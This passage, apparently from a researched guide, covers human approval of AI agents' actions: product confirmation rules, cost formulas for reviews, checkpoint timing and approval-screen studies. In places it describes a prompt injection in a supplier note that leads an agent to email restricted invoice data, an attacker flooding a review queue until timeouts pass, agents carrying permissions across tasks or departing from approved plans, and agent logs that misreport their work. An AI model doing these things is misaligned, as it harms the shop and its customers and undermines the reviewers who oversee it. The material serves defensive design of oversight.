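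An agent's permission can also end when a task does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of "dots", always-on agents that work through one task after another. What the agent was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user saying so explicitly, and the agent had to infer the new limits from records and context. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten in between. None of the violations was severe. A shop might reasonably conclude that an approval for one complaint should expire when that complaint is closed.

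Employees' authority to approve actions also has limits. A shop assistant who may approve a $100 refund cannot authorize a $5,000 one by clicking the same button. Similarly, OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* states that a member's approval cannot override a restriction set by an administrator.

Singapore's governance framework for agents, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, calls for human approval in four situations: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and limits set by the user. Outlier behaviour is the one that a fixed list of actions cannot capture, so AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, combines the type of action with signals about the request, such as its frequency, time of day and origin.

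AWS also warns against using a language model to sort actions if it reads the same untrusted text as the agent. A complaint that gets the agent to refund $800 may also get the second model to rate the refund as low-risk. AWS recommends using fixed rules to make the final decision, and allows a model's assessment only as an extra input that the rules check again. In the shop's case, a rule can compare the refund with the price on the order, and the complaint's wording can't affect the result.

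When the criteria conflict, it makes sense to go by the most worrying one rather than an average. Changing a delivery address is free and usually reversible until the parcel leaves, but an impostor would ask for the same change. A first attempt at sorting the shop's actions might look like this.

| Action | What could go wrong | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Little, if the information stays inside the shop | Run freely |
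| Save a draft reply | Nothing until somebody sends it | Run freely |
| Send a reply | It may contain another customer's data | Ask first |
| Change a delivery address | An impostor could redirect a parcel | Ask first |
| Issue a refund | The shop may not get the money back | Compare costs |
| Change a supplier's bank details | A fraudster could receive every later payment | Leave to a person |
| Get access to another system | The other limits may stop working | Forbid |

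### Where products draw the lines

When OpenAI released its agent Operator in January 2025, it asked the user to confirm before completing any action that affected the outside world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. On sensitive sites, including email services, the user also had to supervise in "watch mode", and the agent paused if they became inactive or left the page. It refused some tasks, including banking transactions and buying or selling shares. For passwords and payment details, OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes a "takeover mode", in which the user typed the information and the agent took no screenshots.

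The model applied these levels fairly consistently. Across 607 test tasks, it asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it and refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it was supposed to refuse. OpenAI says that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Because this is so close to the rate at which the model asked, OpenAI probably assumed that users catch nearly every mistake put in front of them. The reduction would be much smaller if users missed many of those mistakes.

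An average can also hide large differences between actions. Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, asked for approval in 91% of the relevant cases overall, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports 100% for completing financial transactions and for editing permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. It refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, less reliably than two versions of Operator, declining 89% of them compared with 92% and 98%. OpenAI has since withdrawn this agent too, and its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, directs users to ChatGPT Work.

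Current products give users more choice over which actions need their approval. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings for connected apps: ask every time, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. Under the low-risk setting, ChatGPT may ask about a riskier action or refuse it. Riskier actions may include sending messages, editing or deleting records, changing access, making purchases and sharing sensitive data. The standard selectors for a whole account or workspace don't include "allow everything", though it may be available for a single app.

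Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for an agent that works in a web browser. In the first, the user approves each action. In the second, which is the default in the newer side panel, Claude checks its own actions, blocks those it considers unsafe and sometimes asks the user. The third has no approvals and no automatic checks. In all three modes, however, Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings or enter potentially sensitive information into a website, and Anthropic prohibits some actions altogether.

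Put beside Operator, these rules show how differently two companies can sort the same action.

| Action | Operator, January 2025 | Claude in Chrome, current |
|---|---|---|
| Buy something | Asks first | Prohibited |
| Trade shares | Refuses | Prohibited |
| Send an email | Asks first, and the user must watch | Depends on the mode |
| Delete emails | Asks first | Prohibited if permanent |
| Enter card details | The user takes over | Prohibited |

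Under a version of OpenAI's developer guide written for GPT-5.4, the person takes over for the last step of changing a password and for getting past a browser's safety warning. The agent must get a fresh confirmation for deletions, messages and financial transactions. Permission in the original request can be enough for logging in to a site the user named, or for uploading and moving files. In the current, less detailed guide, OpenAI still advises developers to let users decide on purchases, sending data and anything destructive or hard to undo.

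The companies agree on which actions are risky but handle them differently, which is reasonable because they sell to different users and carry different legal risks. An organization can therefore adopt their lists of risky actions more safely than their rules for handling them. For example, a browser agent that may not buy anything is useless to a purchasing department, but an office that never sends money loses nothing by forbidding its agent to send any.

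The benefit of asking also depends on the model. OpenAI tested several models in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. In some runs, the model received a confirmation policy that told it when to stop and get the user's approval. The policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Astra made fewer mistakes without the policy, so confirmation had fewer to prevent. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke failures, so these rates would not apply to a normal week in a shop, but they can still be used to compare the models. The policy is only an instruction to the model, so it doesn't guarantee that a person approves the action, as a gate in the software would.

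### When a review is worth its cost

Sorting tells the shop which actions are worrying but not whether an employee's review would help enough. For that it has to compare the loss a review prevents with what the review costs. An approval gate pays when

p · d · L > c + (1 − p) · f · B

where

- p is the chance that the action is wrong,
- d is the catch rate, the chance that the reviewer stops a wrong action,
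- L is the loss if a wrong action goes through,
- c is the cost of one review,
- f is the chance that the reviewer refuses a good action, and
- B is the cost of refusing a good action.

The left side is the average loss that one review prevents, and the right side is what the gate costs. The shop pays c for every review, and each refusal of a good action costs B. Good actions make up a share 1 − p of the total, and the reviewer refuses a share f of them.

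Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of the refund agent's larger refunds are wrong, each wrong one costs the shop $500, each review costs $1 in employee time, and the reviewer never refuses a good refund. Without a gate, the shop loses an average of $10 per larger refund. How much of that loss a gate prevents depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong refunds the reviewer stops. The table uses two catch rates from research on how often reviewers catch harmful actions.

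| Catch rate | Loss prevented per refund | Cost of review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | $1.36 | $1.00 | Gains $0.36 |
| 5% | $0.50 | $1.00 | Loses $0.50 |

The review breaks even if the employee catches 10% of the wrong refunds, since a tenth of $10 is the $1 that the review costs. Many managers would probably assume that an employee catches half of them, which would make the review seem to save a net $4 each time. At realistic catch rates, it roughly breaks even.

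The shop can turn the rule into a limit for its software. If the other figures stay the same, a review is worth its cost when a wrong refund would cost more than about $370 at the higher catch rate, or more than $1,000 at the lower one. The agent can pay refunds below the limit without asking, unless another criterion is a reason to stop it.

Refusing even a few good actions can make review much less worthwhile. Suppose the reviewer turns down 3% of good refunds, and each refusal costs the shop $40 in complaints and lost business. That raises the average cost of a review by about $1.18, to roughly $2.18. The reviewer would now have to catch almost 22% of wrong refunds for review to cover its cost. A nervous reviewer who refuses anything unusual may therefore lose the shop money, even if they seem careful.

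If the gate relies on the agent to ask for approval, the shop also has to multiply the reviewer's catch rate by the share of cases in which the agent asks. At Operator's rate of 92%, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of the wrong actions they see would stop only about 12.5% of all wrong actions, and the loss prevented per refund would fall from $1.36 to $1.25. A gate enforced by software avoids this reduction.

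The hardest part is finding the numbers. To estimate p, the shop could do what OpenAI did with Operator and let the agent prepare a batch of refunds while somebody thoroughly checks every one before any money moves. If 4 out of 200 are wrong, the best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the gate would then prevent roughly $0.37 to $3.40 in losses per refund. A sample of this size can settle only the clear cases, and in close ones the shop may prefer to keep the gate until it has more data.

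It also has to measure again whenever the supplier changes the model. Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates its reliability. Under the rule, if a new version makes a fifth as many mistakes, the limit for a refund rises from about $370 to about $1,840 at the higher catch rate.

The average predicts losses from attacks less well. The shop can't infer much about next month from a month with no prompt injection, and an attacker who finds a weakness will use it as often and for as much money as the software allows. It is therefore safer to cap the amount in the software than to put a small p into the formula.

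### When a gate pays but does not protect

Now suppose the agent pays suppliers and a wrong payment costs $20,000, with the other figures unchanged. A review still costs $1, but on average it prevents $54.40 of loss if reviewers catch 13.6% of wrong payments, or $20 if they catch 5%, so the gate is well worth adding under the cost rule.

The gate is also a poor defence. Out of 1,000 such payments, 20 are wrong, and the reviewer stops two or three of them at the higher rate and one at the lower. The rest go through and cost the shop about $346,000 at the higher rate or $380,000 at the lower. Some review is plainly better than none, but the rule makes only that comparison and leaves out other ways of paying suppliers.

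One of those is to forbid the agent to pay suppliers and have an employee do it. Say the employee's time costs $30 per payment, and the employee gets 0.5% of payments wrong. The average cost per payment is then $130, with $30 for the work and $100 for the errors. Using the agent with a gate costs about $347 per payment at the higher catch rate. Forbidding the action is much cheaper here, and it stays cheaper unless the employee gets more than about 1.6% of payments wrong. If the employee would make mistakes as often as the agent, taking the job away from the agent only adds work.

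A better check may beat both. AWS suggests that high-risk actions may need several reviewers or "out-of-band" approval, given through a separate channel. For example, an employee at the shop could phone the supplier on a number already on file. If the call costs $15 and catches 90% of wrong payments, the average cost falls to $55. The call gives the employee a source of information that neither the agent nor someone who has hijacked it controls, which an ordinary approval screen often does not provide.

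Averages can also mislead when a single loss could close the business. A shop with $15,000 in the bank may not survive losing a $20,000 payment, even under a policy that does well on average. The shop should forbid the action or cap the amount, even if the formula favours a gate.

The shop also has to include in L the losses that fall on other people, even if it never pays for them. If the agent sends a customer's new address to a violent former partner, the shop may owe only a refund and an apology. If L included only the shop's money and not the customer's safety, the review would seem hardly worth a dollar, yet most people would accept a good deal of delay to prevent that email.

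## When to ask: at every step, at checkpoints, or at the end

A person has to approve an irreversible action before the agent takes it. For the rest of a long task, the shop can choose when to check. Suppose the agent prepares a claim against a lamp supplier. It collects the month's complaints, matches them to orders, picks out that supplier's lamps, adds up the cost and writes the claim. An employee could check every step, check once or twice along the way, or check only the finished claim. Frequent checks interrupt the employee and hold up the agent. But if the agent matches complaints to the wrong orders and nobody checks until the end, all the later steps are wrong too.

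### How people find and fix an agent's mistakes

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use three existing agents for five tasks, such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Participants weren't keen on checking everything either, and one would rather have done the job without an agent.

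When something went wrong, most participants went through the same cycle. They checked the final result, then read through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid that step and everything after it. The agent's list of steps was unreliable. In one hotel booking, a step read "click July 4th" while the screenshot showed 9 July.

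When people check an agent's work late, they have to search more steps to find a mistake and redo more work to fix it, but checking early takes time even if the agent has made no mistake.

### Calculating where the checkpoints go

Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a formula for the average time a task takes the user, including the wait while the agent redoes work. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check after step j. If every step takes equally long to inspect and redo, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

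T(i, j) = C + P · V(j) + Σ Q(m) · [(m − i) · D + F + (j − m + 1) · R + V(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over each step m from i + 1 to j, and

- C is the time to confirm whether the work so far is right,
- P is the chance that all the steps since the last check are right,
- Q(m) is the chance that step m is the first wrong one,
- D is the time to inspect one step during diagnosis,
- F is the time to explain the correction,
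- R is the time the agent takes to redo one step, and
- V is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task from a given step, which is zero once the user has confirmed the last step.

The user always spends C. If the work is right, they carry on from step j. If it is wrong, they inspect the steps up to the error, explain it, wait for the agent to redo the work, and carry on from the last good step. In the full version, times and success rates can differ from step to step.

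Comparing possible checks requires knowing how long the rest of the task will take, so the calculation starts at the end and works backwards. For example, suppose a task has two steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, and each check, each inspected step and each redone step takes one unit of time. The comparison can leave out F, because the user has to explain every error no matter when they find it.

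The calculation starts with the second step, assuming the user has already confirmed the first. The only choice is to check after the second step. This check costs 1 unit, and there is a 20% chance that it leads to one inspection, one redo and another round of checking. The expected cost V therefore satisfies V = 1 + 0.2 × (2 + V), which gives 1.75 units.

For both steps together, checking after each one takes 2 × 1.75 = 3.5 units. If the user checks only at the end, the check takes 1 unit. There is a 20% chance that the first step is wrong, which means one inspection, two redone steps and starting again. There is a 16% chance that the first step is right and the second wrong, which means two inspections, one redone step and the 1.75 units from before. The expected total is therefore T = 1 + 0.2 × (3 + T) + 0.16 × (3 + 1.75), which gives 2.95 units, so checking only at the end takes less.

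| Chance that each step is right | Check only at the end | Check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.95 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 8 |

The extra check is worth making when the agent has less than about a 62% chance of getting each step right.

For a longer task, the program likewise compares every possible next check from each starting point and keeps the one expected to take the least time. A 16-step task has only 136 combinations of starting point and next check. In simulations of such a task, the program placed checks after nearly every step when each step had a 70% chance or less of being right, and only one check, at the end, when the chance was 99%. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, it placed checks closer together there. It spaced checks further apart when checking was slower or redoing steps was faster.

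Zhou and colleagues also simulated checks at random steps. The best random schedules had as many checks as the calculated one and were only slightly slower. An organization that can't estimate a success rate for each step may therefore get most of the benefit by choosing a sensible number of checks.

### Testing the checkpoints with 48 people

The main experiment compared the calculated checkpoints with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people from a university community supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Afterwards, 81% of participants said they preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that these checks disrupted their work.

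Intermediate checks cut the average time per task by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but tasks took 4.5% longer when the error came late. People made more checks, but each took 38% less time on average because they had fewer steps to think about.

The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Six of each person's seven runs contained an error, and the comparison appears to cover only those six. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have had no error, and in those runs intermediate checks would only add time. Participants also waited at the screen while the agent worked. An employee who has to interrupt other work for each check would lose more time.

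The researchers assume that the user always recognises whether the work is right, but in their own first study, participants failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 runs. If an employee approves a wrong step at a checkpoint, the error remains, and they next look for its cause only in the steps after that checkpoint, where they won't find it. More checks then save less time than the formula predicts, and may save none if the employee misses most errors.

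The formula has other assumptions:

- Results are clearly right or wrong.
- The user doesn't know the task well enough to skip steps during diagnosis.
- One error makes everything after it wrong.
- Time is the only cost, and the agent can redo any step.

The supplier claim fits these fairly well until the agent sends it. A batch of unrelated refunds fits less well, since a wrong refund for one customer doesn't affect the next unless the agent has misread the returns policy and repeats the mistake. Redoing a payment doesn't recover the first one, so checkpoints can't replace an approval gate for payments. As future work, Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's accuracy.

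Their figures for agent accuracy are out of date. They describe agents as only about 30% accurate on multi-step tasks, citing tests of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. The experiment's success rates, from 87.5% to 93% per step, also partly reflect the models of that period. Anyone using the formula today should measure their own agent's success rate, because the agent may need far fewer checks.

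### Approving a plan before work starts

Early errors do the most damage, and a person can catch some of them before the agent starts the work. In the plan modes of coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, the agent reads the existing code and writes down which files it will change and how. The developer can ask for revisions, and the agent starts changing files once the developer accepts the plan. The shop's agent could similarly state which complaints it will include in the claim and how it will match them to orders.

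A plan shows what the agent intends to do but may not show the guesses behind it. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about this. One described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's wiki. Six of the ten skimmed plans, limited their reading time or let plans through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect the result, which is sensible if they do inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another skipped a section of a plan when reading it would have saved 30 minutes later.

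Felder and colleagues built a tool that divides the plan into parts, so the developer can challenge an assumption, edit a phase or add a test that the finished work must pass. The agent revises the plan, and they repeat this until the developer accepts it. Sixteen developers compared the tool with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. With the new tool, they commented more on what the software should do and how to verify it, and felt more in control, but they took longer. The extra time seems worthwhile for a large job, but some of the practitioners gave small changes straight to the agent because planning slowed them down.

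An agent may not follow a plan even after a person has carefully approved it. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by coding agents, which found that the agents often departed from the plans they were given. Good plans improved the results, while poor plans led to worse results than having no plan. People also approve most of the plans they see. Plan approval can help a shop catch misunderstandings with little effort, but the shop still needs a person to approve a payment or email before the agent sends it.

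### Letting the agent ask when it is unsure

The agent can also ask what to do when it lacks information, which differs from requesting approval for an action. *LHAW* (2026), a set of long tasks with missing information, lists three drawbacks of asking: the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and the loss of confidence when it asks too much.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a way for an agent to decide when to ask. The agent estimates how well things would go if it asked first, subtracts a penalty for asking, and compares the result with acting at once and perhaps being corrected. If the shop's agent doesn't know whether a regular customer would prefer a refund or a new lamp, it can draft a reply offering one of them, because the employee can correct a draft in seconds, but it should ask before ordering the lamp.

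The timing of the answer also matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents 84 tasks that were missing some information and supplied it at different points. They counted a task as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded. In a set of short tasks, when the goal was unclear, agents succeeded 40% of the time without the information, 78% if it arrived a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths, and 39% at seven tenths. When the missing information was which data to use, an early answer raised success from 33% to 46%, but one halfway through raised it only to 36%.

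Late answers helped more in code repair, where explaining the goal even nine tenths of the way through raised success from 46% to 71%. Both goal results come from about 20 combinations of model and task, so the exact figures are uncertain. It still makes sense for the agent to ask about the goal before it starts, especially since the models in the study tended to ask late or not at all.

If several agents share one employee, each question also delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search the records for an answer, ask a person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent may do better to ask sooner if it has other work to do while it waits for a reply, and to search first if it doesn't. The agent can also keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

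Which question the employee should answer first depends on the whole queue. In one of their examples, the first question is urgent, but the agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. The second is less urgent, and the agent has only a 10% chance of finding its answer. If only these two are waiting, the employee should answer the urgent one first. If a third arrives that only the employee can answer, the employee should start with the second and let the agent search for the answer to the urgent one. If the employee started with the urgent one, the other two would probably both have to wait.

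In 864 invented cases, Wang and colleagues' proposed method reduced the total burden of delays, searches and the person's time by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The method assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the system has the correct probability that a search will succeed. Few shops could estimate that probability, but their agents can still ask early, carry on working and withdraw questions they no longer need answered.

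Questions don't replace approval gates, since an agent that is confidently wrong or hijacked may see no reason to ask.

### How many requests two reviewers can handle

Approval requests wait in a queue too. If the shop's agents send 240 requests an hour and an employee takes 30 seconds to review each one, the requests create two hours of review work every hour. Two reviewers would be busy the whole time, with no time for a break, a difficult case or a phone call.

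The reviewers will fall behind well before that point becomes obvious. Requests arrive unevenly, and a team with no spare capacity can't make up the time it loses when nothing is waiting. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies a standard queueing formula to human review of AI output, treating the reviewers as a single, faster worker. If requests arrive at random and review times vary a lot (with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, for example), the formula gives these waits for the shop's two reviewers.

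| Requests per hour | Share of reviewers' time in use | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 192 | 80% | 1 minute |
| 228 | 95% | 4 minutes 45 seconds |
| 240 | 100% | Grows without limit |

A third reviewer would cut the average wait at 240 requests an hour to about 20 seconds. With two reviewers and 270 requests an hour, about 240 requests would be waiting after an eight-hour day, and the next one would wait about an hour.

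Reviewers may respond to a long queue by checking less. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be rational, because each extra minute on one item delays everything behind it. In their model, a busier reviewer lets more items through unread and spends less time on the rest, even when a busy period also brings riskier items. A manager who sees the queue shrink may conclude that the team is coping. But if the reviewers cut their time per request from 30 seconds to 15, they could handle 480 requests an hour and might catch a smaller share of the bad ones. The shop should therefore track review times as well as waiting times.

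Batching requests can cut interruptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that an agent that needs to write five files should present all five together. The shop could collect routine refunds and show them to an employee at 11 a.m. and 3 p.m. If this saved ten seconds per request in switching between jobs, 240 requests would take 80 minutes instead of 120. But the employee still has to read each refund and be able to reject one without rejecting the rest. A single "approve all" button saves more time mostly by making it easy to skip the reading. Urgent requests shouldn't wait for the next batch.

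Putting urgent requests first changes who waits, but *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, points out that reordering a queue doesn't help when there are more requests than reviewers can handle. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping the number of requests reviewers receive so that each gets enough attention, but the backlog still grows if requests arrive faster than reviewers can handle them. The shop then has to add reviewers, slow the agents down or require approval for fewer actions. If the number of requests doubles each year and the team stays the same size, the share that people can review halves each year.

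### When nobody answers

A request may also go unanswered because the reviewer is ill, in a meeting or asleep. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes software that saves the exact request, lets the agent do other work and resumes the action with the same details once a person approves it. For example, the claim can wait while the agent sorts the next day's complaints.

The shop still has to decide what happens to a request that nobody answers. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the software alerts a second reviewer or a manager, or defaults to a safe outcome, typically blocking the action. Without a limit or a backup reviewer, the agent's work can stall indefinitely. Whoever receives the request next needs the authority to approve it, or the request will just keep waiting.

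If the last time limit passes without a decision, the software must refuse the action. Otherwise the approval gate only delays the action, and it fails at night, during holidays and when the queue is longest. An attacker who wanted an $800 refund could send hundreds of complaints to fill the queue, then wait for the time limit to pass.

Instead of automatically refusing an unanswered request, the software can safely keep it waiting indefinitely, since the action can't happen until somebody answers. That is reasonable when a developer leaves the desk for an hour, because a refusal could throw away useful work. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software that runs an agent's tools, distinguishes work done with a person there to answer questions from work done with nobody there. A company could similarly let requests wait during the working day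 and automatically refuse them in overnight jobs. Waiting suits a shared queue less well, because old requests pile up and the facts behind them change.

An employee who returns from lunch might approve an $80 refund that a colleague has already paid. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, avoids this by rechecking the action against the rules and current information after a person approves it. In *ZeroGate* (2026), a similar design, each approval covers one exact action and expires after five minutes. If the amount or recipient changes, the agent needs a new approval.

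Automatically refusing a request that no one answers in time is a poor fallback when doing nothing causes the harm. If the agent asks to hold a parcel because someone may have stolen the customer's account, a refusal lets the parcel ship. The shop should allow such holds in advance, since an employee can release the parcel later. If no one approves a refund in time, the software should only withhold the payment. It should not tell the customer that the shop has rejected their claim, because an employee should decide that.

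## What to show the person who decides

A company asks an agent to reconcile its supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. A prompt injection in one supplier's note causes the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to email the file to the auditor. The employee reviewing the request sees a tool the agent may use, a recipient the company has approved and an ordinary file name. If the employee approves, the auditor receives data that the company said must not leave the company.

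Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) use this example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* to show the weakness of judging each action alone. They call the email a cumulative violation because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. Showing the recipient's address in bold would help a reviewer catch an email to the wrong person, but not an email to the right person with the wrong data attached. The shop's agent could make the same mistake if it built its claim against the lamp supplier from complaints that contain customers' home addresses.

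Many approval requests show even less than this employee saw. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

Some agents act without showing the user anything first. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, almost all the students were dissatisfied with a task in which the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. The study recommends a preview before any action that is irreversible or visible to outsiders. In the report.csv case, a preview of the email would have helped only if the reviewer had also opened the attachment and remembered the restriction.

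### A screen that states the consequence

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that connects the request to its history for the reviewer. It contains:

- the user's restriction in their original words, here "summary totals only", so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it
- the exact tool, file and recipient, which the software copies from its own record of the request rather than from the agent's description
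- a statement, just above the buttons, of what the action would do in combination with earlier steps
- links from that statement to the steps that support it, with any gaps in the evidence marked as gaps.

For the invoices, the reviewer can see from the statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor. The reviewer has to compare this with the restriction and decide whether it is a violation, because the statement doesn't include that judgment.

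To produce the statement, the software tracks where each file came from by recording what the agent actually does with its tools. When the agent writes a new file, the software links it to every file the agent is known to have used in making it, whether or not the agent copied anything sensitive. This approach is cautious, so even a file of harmless totals may be linked to the invoice rows.

### What 80 reviewers approved

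Hossain and colleagues tested the screen with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions. The scenarios involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
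|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the ordinary request, and another 8.3 points lower with the new screen. The second difference is uncertain because only 20 people used each screen, and they made 29 unsafe approvals out of 120 with the new screen, compared with 39 out of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimate that the new screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from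 a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. A shop therefore has better grounds for showing reviewers the restriction and the history than for choosing one layout over another.

The new screen also made reviewers a little more reluctant to approve harmless requests, which matters because most real requests are harmless. Suppose 20 of a shop's 1,000 requests are unsafe, and its employees behave like the volunteers. Replacing the ordinary request with the new screen would stop about six more unsafe actions, but employees would also refuse about 57 more harmless ones and spend almost five more hours reading. That could be worthwhile for changes to suppliers' bank details, but not for $80 refunds.

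Employees probably wouldn't behave like the volunteers, though. The volunteers caught 45% of the unsafe requests even with the ordinary screen, far more than the 5% or 13.6% in the earlier cost calculations. They had only 12 requests to judge, and on average half of them were unsafe. An employee who sees one unsafe request a week has much less reason to open the evidence, and approval fatigue makes them even less likely to open it.

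The new screen didn't help with every kind of violation. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they used the log or the new screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement is too short to explain how data passed through several files, and suggest adding a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation. These groups are too small to establish whether the new screen helps with such violations.

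### When the software misses the consequence

The volunteers always saw correct statements. In a separate test without reviewers, the researchers checked whether their software could find the consequences by itself. It flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. It also raised five false alerts in 120 harmless cases.

When the software didn't compare the action with the user's own restriction, it detected 37.5% of cumulative violations instead of 86.2%, and its false alerts tripled. A shop therefore can't replace the owner's restriction with a general warning such as "this file may contain sensitive data". An employee who sees that warning on every customer email will also learn nothing from it.

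The software needs a complete record too. When some of the agent's activity was missing from the record, the software detected 63.8% of cumulative violations. Such gaps could easily occur in a shop whose agent works across an email service, a payment service and an old stock system that keeps no usable log.

The same software can block actions without asking anyone. With two small language models as agents, blocking reduced the number of attacks that caused unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 for one and from 58 to 7 for the other, out of 120 each. Each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. It makes little sense to ask an employee to review a clear violation that software can recognise. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases in which evidence is missing and stating plainly what is missing. In the test, the software blocked those cases, and the agent finished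 only 76.7% of its harmless tasks when records were incomplete.

A confident but wrong statement might do more harm than a long log, because it gives the reviewer less reason to look further. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers using this screen would notice such a statement.

### Faster reviews and misplaced confidence

Research at Microsoft gives some reason to worry. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants checked an agent's answers and other results rather than approving individual actions.

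In the first study, the agent displayed its plan, each step and regular screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. In another task, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in a food order, but the cart contained two.

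The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the process, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The checklist also took the longest to review. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price. The shop's employee may be reassured by "checked order, confirmed damage, calculated refund" without knowing whether the agent opened the right order.

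For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full log and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the ordinary log and four with the new display.

| Result | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
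| Average confidence when they missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy is only two more correct judgments out of 48, so it could easily be due to chance. The rise in confidence is larger but also uncertain with so few people. Greater confidence would matter in a workplace, because it may make employees less likely to ask a colleague before approving an action.

The green check marks may have contributed. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so it showed a check mark even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. In Hossain and colleagues' study, by contrast, reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the new screen than with the log. The results may differ because Hossain and colleagues' reviewers saw correct facts from an independent record. A shop should therefore be wary of any check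 mark that comes from the agent.

The list of assumptions seems worth keeping. Participants liked it, and some used it to find errors. For example, the agent had assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, which affected the ticket price. The shop's agent could state that it assumed a customer wanted a refund rather than a new lamp, and an employee who knows the customer could correct it.

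The first version of Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) recommends short, clear approval requests instead of long logs or raw data. That makes sense for reviewers who would skim anything longer, but the shortest request in Hossain and colleagues' study led to the most unsafe approvals. A shop can keep requests short without hiding the evidence if it puts the restriction and the consequence first and lets the employee open the log from the request.

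### Reviewing finished work as a diagram

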